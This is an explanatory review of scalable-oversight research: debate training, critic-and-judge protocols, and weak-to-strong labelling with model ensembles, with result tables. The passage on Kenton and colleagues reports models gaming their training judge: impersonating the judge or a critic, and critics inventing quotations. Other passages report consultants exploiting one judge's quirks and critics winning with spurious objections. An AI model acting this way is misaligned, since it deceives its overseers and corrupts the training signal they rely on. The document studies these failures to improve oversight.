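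Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters for real. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and finetuned it on transcripts of human and GPT-4 debates. It then debated copies of itself. Each time the model in training had to speak, they sampled two speeches and continued the debate from both. The reward for a speech, r, was the judge's average confidence in that debater's side at the end. They turned the rewards for two competing speeches into a target probability that the first is better:

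P(first is better) = 1 / (1 + e^(−7 × (r₁ − r₂)))

If the judge ended up 80% confident after one speech and 60% after the other, the target is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4)), or about 0.80. The training then moves the model towards preferring the first speech with that probability. Direct preference optimization, the method they adapted, normally uses only the fact that the first speech won, but their version also uses the margin. The training doesn't use the correct answers to the questions.

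The fully trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, up from 31% before self-play, and judges who read its debates were 4 points more accurate. Consultants trained in the same way became more persuasive without making the judge any more accurate. The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than before, while the consultant quoted less and repeated itself. Debaters' arguments that persuaded the training judge also tended to persuade a different model. This was much less true of consultants' arguments, which suggests that the consultants had learned the quirks of one judge.

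The judge in this experiment was GPT-4-Turbo, finetuned on human verdicts. It was much larger than the debaters and weaker only because it could not read the story, so the result doesn't show that training helps a judge that reasons less well than the debaters.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) come closer to that case in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, using the verdicts of a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the reward. Nothing was hidden from the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

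In the debate version, the same model also trained as a critic that was rewarded more when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on correct answers. The debate version's accuracy also held up as training continued. This stability is probably more important than the small gain of two points, because without correct answers nobody would know when to stop training.

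This only worked after the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. The researchers think debate training leads models to fool the judge unless something restrains them. They also tested a judge that could not reason before answering and had to reply in under 50 words. Letting the model answer the critic clearly improved results with this judge, but not with the normal one. So an extra turn can help when the judge is weak and the debaters are trained. But the critic often invented quotations, and the replies relied on bold type, capital letters and accusations.

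Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 with a smaller open model and easier mathematics. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solutions became more accurate there too, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

### Which format for which task

- **The answer is in a source that the judge cannot read.** Use two debaters with assigned sides and software that checks their quotations. If the judge could read the source, even slowly, it is better to let it do so.
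- **The judge can see everything, and a solution is right or wrong** (code, mathematics, logic). Use one proposer and one critic who is free to agree. Add a reply only if the judge is very weak, and check beforehand that the critic is better than the judge at spotting errors.
- **A weak model will train on the transcripts and then label data**, as in the procedure of Lang and colleagues. Three turns with assigned sides is the only format with direct support. Two independent arguments, one for each side, are cheaper and worth trying first.
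- **The answer is a matter of preference**, as in AnthropicHH. No format has good support, and the best student there scored 50.2%.
- **The debaters will train against the judge.** Limit the length of their arguments, and keep some questions with known answers aside to check whether the judge is still right as often as it was at the start.

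## Getting a weak model to make use of a debate

A good argument improves a label only if the weak model can follow it, check it and weigh it against the opposing argument. Lang and colleagues trained their weak models to do this on thousands of debates with ground-truth labels. About a year earlier, another group tried debate on the same science questions with a smaller model that had no such training, and the labels got slightly worse.

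### Debate with an untrained judge

Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, also used SciQ and the Qwen family, but with smaller models. Qwen-1.8B-chat was the weak supervisor, and Qwen-7B was both debater and student. They prompted the weak supervisor, without finetuning it, to read the arguments and reply with only "Yes" or "No", and used its replies as the labels.

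For each item, two copies of Qwen-7B wrote explanations, one of why the proposed answer was correct and one of why it was incorrect. In the second and third rounds, each copy received the other's explanation and revised its own. The weak supervisor received only the latest pair. Sang and colleagues also tested a simpler kind of help, in which Qwen-7B wrote a short note of background knowledge. It was given the question but not the proposed answer, so the note didn't argue for or against that answer.

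The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Help for the weak supervisor | Weak supervisor | Strong student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6 | 82.6 |
| Debate, one round | 64.2 | 81.9 |
| Debate, two rounds | 66.2 | 82.2 |
| Debate, three rounds | 66.7 | 82.2 |
| Background note | 74.9 | 84.8 |

One round of debate lowered the weak supervisor's score by 3.4 points, and two more rounds recovered most of the loss. The remaining differences are small enough to be noise, so three rounds of debate seem to have had no useful effect. The background note added 7.3 points, with gains in four of the five school subjects. The 1.8B model could therefore use text from the stronger model, but it had trouble with text that argued both ways.

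*Strong Empowered and Aligned Weak Mastered Annotation for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Li et al., 2025) later used a similar division of labor for preference data. The strong model organises its knowledge of each item into a small decision tree, and the weak model picks out the informative parts and chooses the label.

In one of the failures that Sang and colleagues print, the question was what organic chemistry studies the chemistry of, and the proposed answer was "hydrogen". One debater defended this answer by arguing that hydrogen is the most abundant element in living organisms. The other objected that organic chemistry is about compounds that contain carbon. The first argument is true by atom count but irrelevant, and the second settles the question. The weak supervisor answered "Yes", accepting hydrogen. Without the debate, it correctly rejected hydrogen, although its explanation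 was muddled and never mentioned that the right answer is carbon. The plain prompt let it reply in full sentences, but it gave its verdict in the first one, so it had no extra room to reason beforehand.

### Why the two studies might disagree

Sang and colleagues offer two explanations. They suggest that their debaters, as base models, followed instructions poorly, and that a long text with two opposing lines of argument was too much for a model of 1.8 billion parameters. They also suggest that debate suits matters of opinion better than questions with a definite answer. The second explanation is hard to accept now, because debate helped Lang and colleagues' student most on SciQ, where the questions have definite answers.

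The two experiments differ in at least five ways. Lang and colleagues' weak supervisor was about four times larger, and it got 90.0% of SciQ items right without help, compared with 67.6% for the other supervisor. They finetuned it on debates. Their debaters had twice as many parameters. The weak supervisor read the whole transcript instead of only the final statements, and it produced probabilities, which they averaged over four models.

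Finetuning seems the most likely reason that debate did no harm in the later study. A finetuned model can learn to ignore useless transcripts, while a prompted model has no way to discover that they are useless. But this is a guess, because no experiment has varied the differences between the studies one at a time.

The results also conflict less than they seem to, because neither study clearly shows a single weak model benefiting from a debate on SciQ. When Lang and colleagues used one weak model instead of four, debate made almost no difference to the student's accuracy on that dataset. They suspect that a single small model cannot make full use of a long debate. They report accuracy only for the students, so their results don't directly show that a weak model labels better after reading a debate.

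### Five pairs of models

A larger experiment with untrained judges comes closer to showing when a weak model can use an argument. It grew out of a February 2026 report by Elasky and Nakasako that debate had done worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions and better in only one. The worst results came from programming tasks in which two copies of GPT-5-mini each wrote a program and then argued about the programs in front of a GPT-5-nano judge. The judge approved 90% of wrong programs after a debate, 39% after separate defences, and 30% when it saw only the programs. Elasky and Nakasako thought a judge that sees two confident speakers answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right.

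Their next paper, with Naman Goyal, attributed much of the problem to the data. Some task descriptions were ambiguous and some tests were faulty. In one task the description implied a list of ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten and the judge approved, so all three were marked wrong.

Elasky and colleagues therefore switched to tasks with more reliable answers. They used 976 programming competition problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver has to work out a rule from a few example grids and apply it to fill in a new grid exactly. The judge could see everything. The proposer gave a solution, the critic gave a verdict on it, and the two then made two rounds of simultaneous speeches before the judge decided whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the same judge assessed solutions with no commentary and solutions with only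 the proposer's defence (consultancy).

In each of the five pairs of models tested, the debaters could solve more of the tasks than the judge could. The difference was largest between Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 62.5% of the puzzles, and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, which solved 12.5%.

Accuracy would be a misleading score here because the proposers were right more often than wrong. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, solved about 61% of the puzzles, so a judge that approved everything it wrote would be 61% accurate and completely useless. Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1 instead. It starts with a separate score for each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect":

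F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect". For the judge that approves everything, 0.608 of all items are hits on "correct", 0.392 are false alarms, and none are misses, so its F1 for "correct" is 1.216 / 1.608 = 0.756. Its F1 for "incorrect" is zero because it never gives that verdict, so its macro-F1 is 0.378.

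The table gives the judge's macro-F1 in three conditions and the critic's macro-F1, treating the critic's agreement or disagreement as a verdict. The critic's scores are calculated from the paper's counts of right and wrong stances.

| Debaters / judge | Task | Judge, solution only | Critic | Judge, consultancy | Judge, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
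| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

In the first three pairs, debate beat consultancy by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points (one point is 0.01 macro-F1). In the last two, the differences were 1.4 and −0.2 points, neither significant. The experiment was large enough to rule out gains of more than about three to five points in those two pairs, but not smaller ones.

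Giving the judge more one-sided text did not have the same effect. For two of the code pairs, Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant that wrote and defended its own solution. The Qwen3.5-35B judge did no better than with one consultant, and the Qwen3-4B judge did 5.6 points worse.

### The critic has to be a better judge than the judge

In the first three rows, the critic classified solutions 12 to 20 points better than the judge did alone. In the last two rows, it did no better or did worse. Where debate helped, the judge ended up within about three points of the critic's score. A critic can only give the judge information it has, and in two of the pairs it had none that the judge lacked.

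Whether models are better at checking answers than at producing them doesn't predict where debate will help, though people often expect debate to work for this reason. Models were better at checking in all five pairs, including the two that gained nothing from debate.

A further test on the first pair supports the explanation. Elasky and colleagues kept all the transcripts but replaced the 35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the critic. The judge's score rose from 0.66 to 0.80 with only the solution and from 0.69 to 0.81 with consultancy, but only from 0.83 to 0.84 with debate. The advantage of debate over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3 because the new judge could already do most of what the critic had done for the old one.

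Debate's 14.0-point advantage also comes partly from the prompt's wording. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example for itself. When Elasky and colleagues removed these instructions, the 35B judge improved by about eight points with consultancy and by one with debate, which cut debate's advantage to 7.3 points. They regard 7.3 as the safer estimate for this pair. They did not repeat the test on the two puzzle pairs, so those gains may be somewhat inflated too.

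Telling a judge to be careful can make it worse. In transcripts where the judge had overruled a proposer and critic who were both right, Elasky and colleagues found that it had often invented a fault. In one case it rejected a working program on the grounds that one line would overwrite the last entry in a list, when the line just above prevented that. The instruction to look for a counterexample seems to have encouraged the judge to make one up. But the simpler prompt isn't better for every model. It lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores by two to seven points, perhaps partly because more of that judge's replies were in an unreadable format.

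### Checking an argument or taking its word

The judge must also do something with the critic's objection. It can test the objection, for example by tracing the program on the input that the critic says will break it, or it can treat the objection as testimony, summarising what each side said and then picking a side.

A programming problem about trees illustrates the first kind of judge. A tree here is a set of points, starting from one called the root, where every other point hangs from exactly one parent. A point's subtree is the point and everything below it. The program had to build a tree with *n* points whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*, or report that no such tree exists. The proposer's program gave up if *s* was less than *n*. That limit is too low, because the root's subtree contains all *n* points and each of the other *n* − 1 points has a subtree of at least one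 point, so the sum is at least 2*n* − 1.

Without a critic, the judge checked the three sample inputs in the problem statement and one trivial case, ticked them all off in a table and approved the program. With a critic, it read the critic's claim that the limit should be 2*n* − 1, derived this itself and tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3. The smallest possible sum is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, but the program would still build a tree. The judge correctly rejected the program after checking this one small claim, without having to solve the problem itself.

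The other example comes from the gpt-oss pair. A program printed 4 for the input 0, when it should have printed 1. The critic named this input in its last speech. The judge then wrote a table of checks, and in the row for 0 it claimed that the program had a special case that printed 1. The program had no such case. The judge dismissed the critic's objection and put its confidence at 99%.

Elasky and colleagues had a Claude Opus model read the judges' verdicts and record whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. The table shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did so.

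| Debaters / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Critic's first message | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The judges that gained from debate nearly always worked through the problem themselves. The other two did less of this once a critic was involved, and the gpt-oss judge almost stopped. This seems to be because it had the critic's opinion to rely on.

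These rates are approximate because one model did all the scoring, no person checked its scores, and the margin of error on each figure for the code pairs is 10 to 13 points. The fall from 82% to 16% is too large for these uncertainties to matter.

A more serious limitation is that the two conditions always went together. In three pairs the critic was better than the judge and the judge checked its claims, and in the other two neither was true. Five pairs are not enough to tell which condition produced the gain, or whether both reflect more capable models. The swap to a 122B judge is weak evidence that the critic's advantage matters, because it removed that advantage and most of the gain went away, even though the new judge was presumably at least as willing to check claims.

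### One message from the critic was enough

Rebuttals added so little because they rarely changed a verdict. In the three pairs that gained, the judge reached the same verdict with and without the later speeches on 94% to 99% of items. The later speeches changed more of the Qwen3-4B judge's 988 verdicts, moving 104 from rejection to approval and 28 the other way, but they did not significantly improve its score.

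Stopping after the first message also saves money. Elasky and colleagues estimate that a full debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.6 cost $1.55 per puzzle, while the critic's first message plus a verdict cost $0.76. They did not test whether rebuttals are useful for training debaters.

### Mathematics, and judges that follow the critic

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) added more than 700 competition-level mathematics problems for three of the pairs. The table gives the judge's macro-F1.

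| Debaters / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Critic's first message | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

They count the first two pairs as successes, for a total of five of eight combinations of models and task. That is fair when debate is compared with consultancy. But all three judges did worse with consultancy than with the bare solution, because the judges tended to believe the defence. Compared with the bare solution, debate helped only the first pair. The earlier results are stronger by this comparison, since debate beat the bare solution by 15 to 19 points in all three pairs that gained.

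Mathematics may be a bad test of debate. The first version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* rejected problems of this kind because the models often reached the right final answer through steps that made no sense, even on olympiad problems published only months before. A critic can then find a real error in the reasoning, and a judge who believes the critic will reject a correct answer.

The update also measured the judges' recall, the share of the cases they should catch that they do catch, when the critic was right and when it was wrong. When the critic was wrong, recall fell from 0.875 to 0.466 for the Qwen3.5-35B judge, from 0.903 to 0.564 for the gpt-oss judge, and from 0.775 to 0.522 for the Qwen3-4B judge. Some of this drop is to be expected, because the questions the critic gets wrong are probably harder. Still, Elasky and colleagues conclude that much of the gain probably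 comes from the critic being a better classifier, with the judge "likely just rubber stamping".

This seems to conflict with the verification rates, where the same Qwen3.5-35B judge did its own working in nearly every correct verdict. It may be that a judge can write out a derivation and still end up at the conclusion the critic suggested. The verification rates also cover only correct verdicts, so they don't show how the judge behaves when the critic misleads it. The critics were wrong fairly often, endorsing a faulty solution in 7% to 20% of all cases and, on the programming problems, objecting to a sound one in 3% to 11%. In every pair, the judge and critic came from the same developer and usually the same family of models, so they may share blind spots.

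In weak-to-strong training, this creates the same danger as letting the debaters choose their sides, because the student would learn the strong model's mistakes.

### Two objections from Julian Michael

Julian Michael, who led the 2023 study with human debaters, raised two objections in a comment on the post. The first was that this isn't really debate, because the critic may agree with the proposer and both can win. He said it "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", and he thinks oversight research has to test models that argue against each other. Elasky and colleagues accepted the description and say they want to train models on both the cooperative and the adversarial version. Until somebody does, we can learn little from their results about a critic that could gain by misleading the judge.

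Michael's second objection was that macro-F1 is higher for judges that spread their verdicts evenly, while consultancy makes judges more likely to approve. Suppose half of the solutions are correct and two judges guess at random, one approving half of them and the other 90%. He gave their F1 scores as 0.5 and 0.18. That overstates the problem, because 0.18 is roughly the second judge's F1 for the "incorrect" verdict alone, and its macro-F1 is about 0.40. Even so, a ten-point gap between two guessing judges would be enough to explain most of the reported gains.

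Elasky and colleagues replied with a calculation for the Qwen3.5-122B pair on code. The judge approved 79.0% of solutions after a debate and 86.4% after consultancy. A judge approving solutions at random at those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, so the difference in approval rates explains about one of the 14 points.

They also recalculated the gains using balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct solutions the judge approves and the share of wrong solutions it rejects. A judge that guesses gets 50%, however often it approves. The table shows the gain of debate over consultancy in percentage points.

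| Debaters / judge | Task | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +10.8 | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +10.9 | +13.1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +7.6 | +14.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Mathematics | +2.5 | +6.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Mathematics | +5.0 | +5.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.3 | +1.1 |
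| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | +1.5 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | +0.6 | −0.7 |

The first five rows are significant on both measures and the last three on neither, so the gains are real despite the objection about the metric. In plain accuracy, though, they are a sixth to a third smaller on the puzzles and about half as large on code.

### A check to run before using debate

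Elasky and colleagues recommend testing a critic and a judge on a small set of questions with known answers before relying on them for labels. With a few additions based on the results above, the test has four steps.

1. Collect questions from the task itself. A hundred or so will reveal only a large effect. With 120 puzzles, the Gemini pair's gain of 14.0 points had a margin running from 6 to 23, and with 976 programming problems the same gain had a margin of 10.5 to 17.8.
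2. Have the judge label the solutions with no commentary, and have the critic agree or disagree with each one. Compare their balanced accuracy. If the critic is not clearly ahead, stop here and use the judge alone, or find a better critic.
3. Show the judge the critic's first message and measure again. The score to beat is the judge's own score from step 2, since consultancy can make a judge worse and so make debate look good.
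4. Read a sample of verdicts, including wrong ones and ones where the critic was wrong. Look for whether the judge tried the input that the critic named, and whether the things it says about the solution are actually in the solution.

The second step does not fit the procedure of Lang and colleagues well because its debaters are assigned sides, a problem Elasky and colleagues warn about. If a debater must object to every answer, its objections don't show which answers it believes are wrong. The nearest substitute is probably to ask the strong model directly whether each answer is correct and compare its judgments with the weak model's.

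The third step is easy to adapt. The first half of the data already has ground-truth labels, so one can hold back a few hundred of its items, finetune one weak model on the rest with debate transcripts and another without them, and compare the two models on the held-back items. If the model trained with transcripts labels those items no more accurately than the other, debates are not worth generating for a single weak model on that task.

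## Why several weak models label better than one

In both SciQ studies, a single weak model gained little or nothing from reading a debate. Lang and colleagues got most of their improvement by training four weak models and averaging their predictions. Averaging does almost nothing unless the models make different mistakes, so the improvement depends heavily on what makes the four models differ.

### What averaging removes

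Suppose k weak models label the same items. A model's error on an item is the probability it gives that the proposed answer is correct, minus 1 if the answer is correct or 0 if it isn't. Assume that each model's errors average zero across the items and have variance s, and that the errors of any two models have correlation r, which is 0 if the errors are uncorrelated and 1 if they are identical.

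The averaged label's error is the mean of the k models' errors. Its variance is the sum of the error covariances over all k² ordered pairs of models, divided by k². The k pairs that match a model with itself contribute s each, and the other k(k − 1) pairs contribute r·s each.

variance of the mean = [k·s + k(k − 1)·r·s] / k² = r·s + (1 − r)·s/k

Each model's error can be split into a shared part with variance r·s and a private part with variance (1 − r)·s. Averaging k models divides the private variance by k and doesn't change the shared variance. With four models and r = 0.9, the variance is 0.9s + 0.1s/4 = 0.925s, so training three extra models removes only 7.5% of it. With r = 0.5, the variance is 0.5s + 0.5s/4 = 0.625s, so the extra models remove 37.5%.

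| Models averaged | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000s | 1.000s | 1.000s |
| 2 | 0.500s | 0.750s | 0.950s |
| 3 | 0.333s | 0.667s | 0.933s |
| 4 | 0.250s | 0.625s | 0.925s |
| 6 | 0.167s | 0.583s | 0.917s |
| No limit | 0 | 0.500s | 0.900s |

Adding more models can't reduce the variance below r·s. Averaging also can't correct a bias that all the models share. If they all favor the debater who speaks last, their average will favor that debater just as much.

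Rearranging the same formula shows that k models are worth k / (1 + (k − 1)·r) independent votes. Four models are worth 1.6 votes at r = 0.5 and 1.08 at r = 0.9. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this for nine language models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the answer given by most of 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 votes. The first five were worth 90% as many votes as all nine. At the same average correlation, adding more models could never raise the total above 1/r, or about 2.6 votes.

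The panel was right 72.0% of the time on this dataset, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, although nobody could have identified that member without known answers. Kohli also tried weighting the judges by their accuracy and estimating their reliability from how they agreed. These methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlated errors.

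Judges from the same developer were only slightly more alike than judges from different developers. This is mildly encouraging for Lang and colleagues, whose four weak models are all copies of Qwen-7B. But those four are also trained on the same questions and labels, so they probably make many of the same errors.

### Four debates against four seeds

Lang and colleagues compared two ways of making the four weak models differ. In a finetune ensemble, the models read the same transcripts and differ only in the random seed used for finetuning. In a debate ensemble, described above, each model reads its own transcripts.

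In the electromagnet example, one weak model leaned towards the wrong answer because its transcript lacked a key reply. In a finetune ensemble, all four models might have read that transcript. They would then share the mistake, and averaging would not remove it. With separate debates, it affects only one of the four models. Qwen-14B's consistent mistakes would still appear in every transcript, because it writes all of them.

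The table gives the strong student's accuracy in per cent for each kind of label, with the PGR in brackets.

| Source of the weak labels | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | AnthropicHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weak model, no debate | 91.5 (0.44) | 88.0 (0.51) | 88.2 (0.30) | 49.5 (0.35) |
| One weak model with debates | 91.7 (0.50) | 88.2 (0.56) | 88.4 (0.39) | 49.5 (0.35) |
| Finetune ensemble | 91.8 (0.53) | 88.3 (0.59) | 88.4 (0.39) | 49.7 (0.45) |
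| Debate ensemble | 92.6 (0.76) | 88.7 (0.69) | 88.8 (0.57) | 50.2 (0.70) |
| Strong ceiling | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.8 | 50.8 |

Subtracting each row from the next splits the total gain into three steps, here in percentage points.

| Step | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | AnthropicHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add one debate to each item | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Average four models that read the same debates | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
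| Give each model its own debates | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

A single debate per item added 0 to 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from noise. Averaging over different debates accounted for more than half of the gain on every dataset and about two thirds overall. Lang and colleagues conclude that diverse arguments are the key to the ensemble's success.

The debates could be giving the weak models useful arguments that each model uses unreliably, so that the benefit appears only after averaging. Or they could mainly be making the models disagree, in which case another source of variety that takes less compute might work as well. Training four weak models on four different texts of another kind, with everything else the same, would help tell these explanations apart, but Lang and colleagues did not do this. Their consultancy and market-making experiments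 would come close to this test if they also used four models, and the poor results would then suggest that variety alone isn't enough.

Lang and colleagues also varied the debate ensemble from three to six members on SciQ and AnthropicHH. Accuracy rose noticeably from three to four members and then stayed about the same, so they took four as the best size.

The formula predicts a smoother curve. Going from three members to four removes (1 − r)·s/12 of variance, because 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, and going from four to six removes the same amount, because 1/4 − 1/6 = 1/12. Averaging alone therefore doesn't easily explain a clear jump followed by a flat line, and some of the jump is probably chance. Four is still a reasonable choice, but three or five probably would have been too.

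### Bagging and boosting

Sang and colleagues also tried the two classic ways of building an ensemble on SciQ, using models from the GPT-2 family and no debates.

Bagging trains each member on a different random sample of the training data, then averages the members' predictions or takes a vote. For their main version, Sang and colleagues drew 10,000 items for each member from a pool of 10,000, putting each item back after drawing it. Each sample therefore contains about 63% of the pool, with some items repeated. They also tried smaller samples without repeats. Accuracy improved as these samples grew from 4,000 to 7,000 items, then levelled off or fell slightly at larger sizes, which they attributed to the members becoming too similar.

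The bagged ensembles generally needed more than five members to beat a single model trained on all the data, and the gains flattened after ten. Sang and colleagues settled on 17 copies of GPT-2-small or seven of GPT-2-medium. They also made a 13-member ensemble out of GPT-2-medium by taking predictions from 13 of its layers. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Weak supervisor | Its own accuracy | GPT-2-medium student | GPT-2-large student | GPT-2-XL student |
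|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPT-2-small | 66.1 | 65.9 | 67.6 | 68.2 |
| 17 bagged GPT-2-small | 68.9 | 67.8 | 68.8 | 68.2 |
| One GPT-2-medium | 69.4 | | 71.7 | 73.0 |
| 7 bagged GPT-2-medium | 71.4 | | 72.7 | 73.8 |
| 13 layers of GPT-2-medium | 71.9 | | 72.1 | 73.1 |

Bagging made the GPT-2-small supervisor 2.8 points more accurate. The medium student gained 1.9 points from the better labels, the large student 1.2 and the XL student nothing. Sang and colleagues think the gap between the supervisor and the XL student was too wide for the better labels to help.

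The gain for the supervisor may also be smaller than it looks. In the boosting experiment, which used the same set-up, a single GPT-2-small scored 68.5%, only 0.4 points below the 17 bagged models. Sang and colleagues don't explain why the single model's score differs between the bagging and boosting experiments.

In the last two rows of the table, the 13-layer ensemble was the more accurate supervisor, but both students learned more from the seven bagged models. The differences are small. If they are real, the accuracy of the weak labels isn't enough to predict how much a student will gain from them.

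Boosting trains the members one after another, so that each concentrates on the earlier members' mistakes. AdaBoost does this by giving misclassified items more weight in the next round. Gradient boosting trains each new member to reduce the error that remains after combining the earlier members. Both should produce members with less correlated errors, as the formula requires.

With three rounds of AdaBoost, the GPT-2-small supervisor went from 68.5% to 68.6%, and all three students got slightly worse. Gradient boosting raised the supervisor to 69.5%, but the medium student didn't change, large improved by 0.8 points and XL fell by 0.6. The problem was that later members were less accurate. AdaBoost's first three scored 68.5%, 63.8% and 52%, and the last is close to guessing. Once the training data consisted mostly of hard items, new models could learn very little from it. Boosting may well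 have lowered r, but it raised s for each new member.

Sang and colleagues then combined an ensemble with the background notes that had helped their Qwen-1.8B supervisor, running the whole process 11 times. Qwen-7B's output is partly random, so it worded the note differently each time, and the supervisor's answers varied with the note. Combining the 11 answers raised the supervisor's accuracy from 74.9% to 76.8% and the student's from 84.8% to 85.1%. Using more runs helped little, and Sang and colleagues suspect the runs were too similar.

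The first note had already added far more than averaging did, so most of the gain here came from the help itself. In Lang and colleagues' experiment, most of the gain came from averaging. Perhaps a weak model can use a background note immediately, while a debate is harder to use and its effect varies more between transcripts.

### Weak models that differ more

Sang and colleagues suggested building ensembles from models of similar size but different architecture. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, did this on SciQ with five models of about one billion parameters, each from a different family. Their accuracies ranged from 68.5% to 73.1%. The student was Qwen-7B, with a ceiling accuracy of 89.8%.

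Any two of the five gave the same answer on about 75% of the test items. It is possible to work out r from this. The models were wrong 28.8% of the time on average. If two of them disagree on 25% of items, each is wrong alone on about 12.5%, and both are wrong together on the remaining 16.3%. Independent errors would coincide on 0.288² = 8.3% of items. The correlation is therefore

r = (0.163 − 0.083) / (0.288 × 0.712) ≈ 0.39

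This is almost exactly the figure for Kohli's judges. At r = 0.39, five models cut the variance to about 0.51s.

Even so, averaging did not clearly help the student. In the simplest version, the student trained on all five sets of labels with equal weights, which amounts to training on their mean. It reached 83.2%, the same as a student trained only on labels from TinyLlama, the best of the five weak models. With labels from three weak models, the student did worse than with labels from the best single one.

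The results improved when Cui and colleagues added the training term from Burns and colleagues that strengthens the student's confidence in its own predictions. With this term, the best single supervisor gave 84.3%, the average of five gave 85.3%, and a Bayesian combination gave 86.6%. In the Bayesian version, the student predicts how much evidence there is for each answer as well as which is more likely. Two units of evidence for each side and 20 units for each side both give a probability of 0.5, but the first means that little is known and the second that the evidence is evenly divided. The student can therefore treat a few conflicting weak labels as a small sample of opinion rather than as a precise probability to copy.

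Plain averaging works best when the members are about equally good. *EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives better members more weight. Its weak models write answers as text, so there is no single probability to average, and the method combines the models one token at a time. At each step, it takes a weighted sum of the models' probabilities for the next token and draws a token from the result. All the models then continue from that token.

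The training borrows from AdaBoost. Tokens that the earlier models got wrong appear more often in the next model's training data. Each model's weight α depends on its error rate ε and on the error rate ε₀ that the model had before any finetuning:

α = ln[(1 − ε)/ε] + ln[ε₀/(1 − ε₀)]

If ε₀ is 0.6, a model with an error rate of 0.3 gets a weight of 1.25, and one with an error rate of 0.5 gets 0.41. A model that is no better than before finetuning would get a weight of zero, and training stops when finetuning produces one. This rule guards against the useless later models that spoiled Sang and colleagues' boosting.

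The next table gives results for up to five copies of Qwen2.5-3B supervising Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of multiple-choice questions (accuracy in per cent).

| Dataset | One weak model | Weak ensemble | Student of one model | Student of ensemble | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science) | 54.0 | 57.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 59.4 |
| Quartz (cause and effect) | 81.3 | 85.2 | 85.0 | 88.1 | 88.8 |
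| Math-mc (mathematics) | 61.7 | 64.0 | 62.9 | 65.0 | 65.9 |

The students gained 2.0 to 3.2 points from the ensemble and nearly reached the ceiling. But they also trained on the correctly labelled half of the data, which Burns and colleagues' students did not. A student trained on that half alone scored 56.0, 83.5 and 62.9. A single weak model's labels added at most 1.5 points to those scores, and the ensemble's labels added 2.1 to 4.6.

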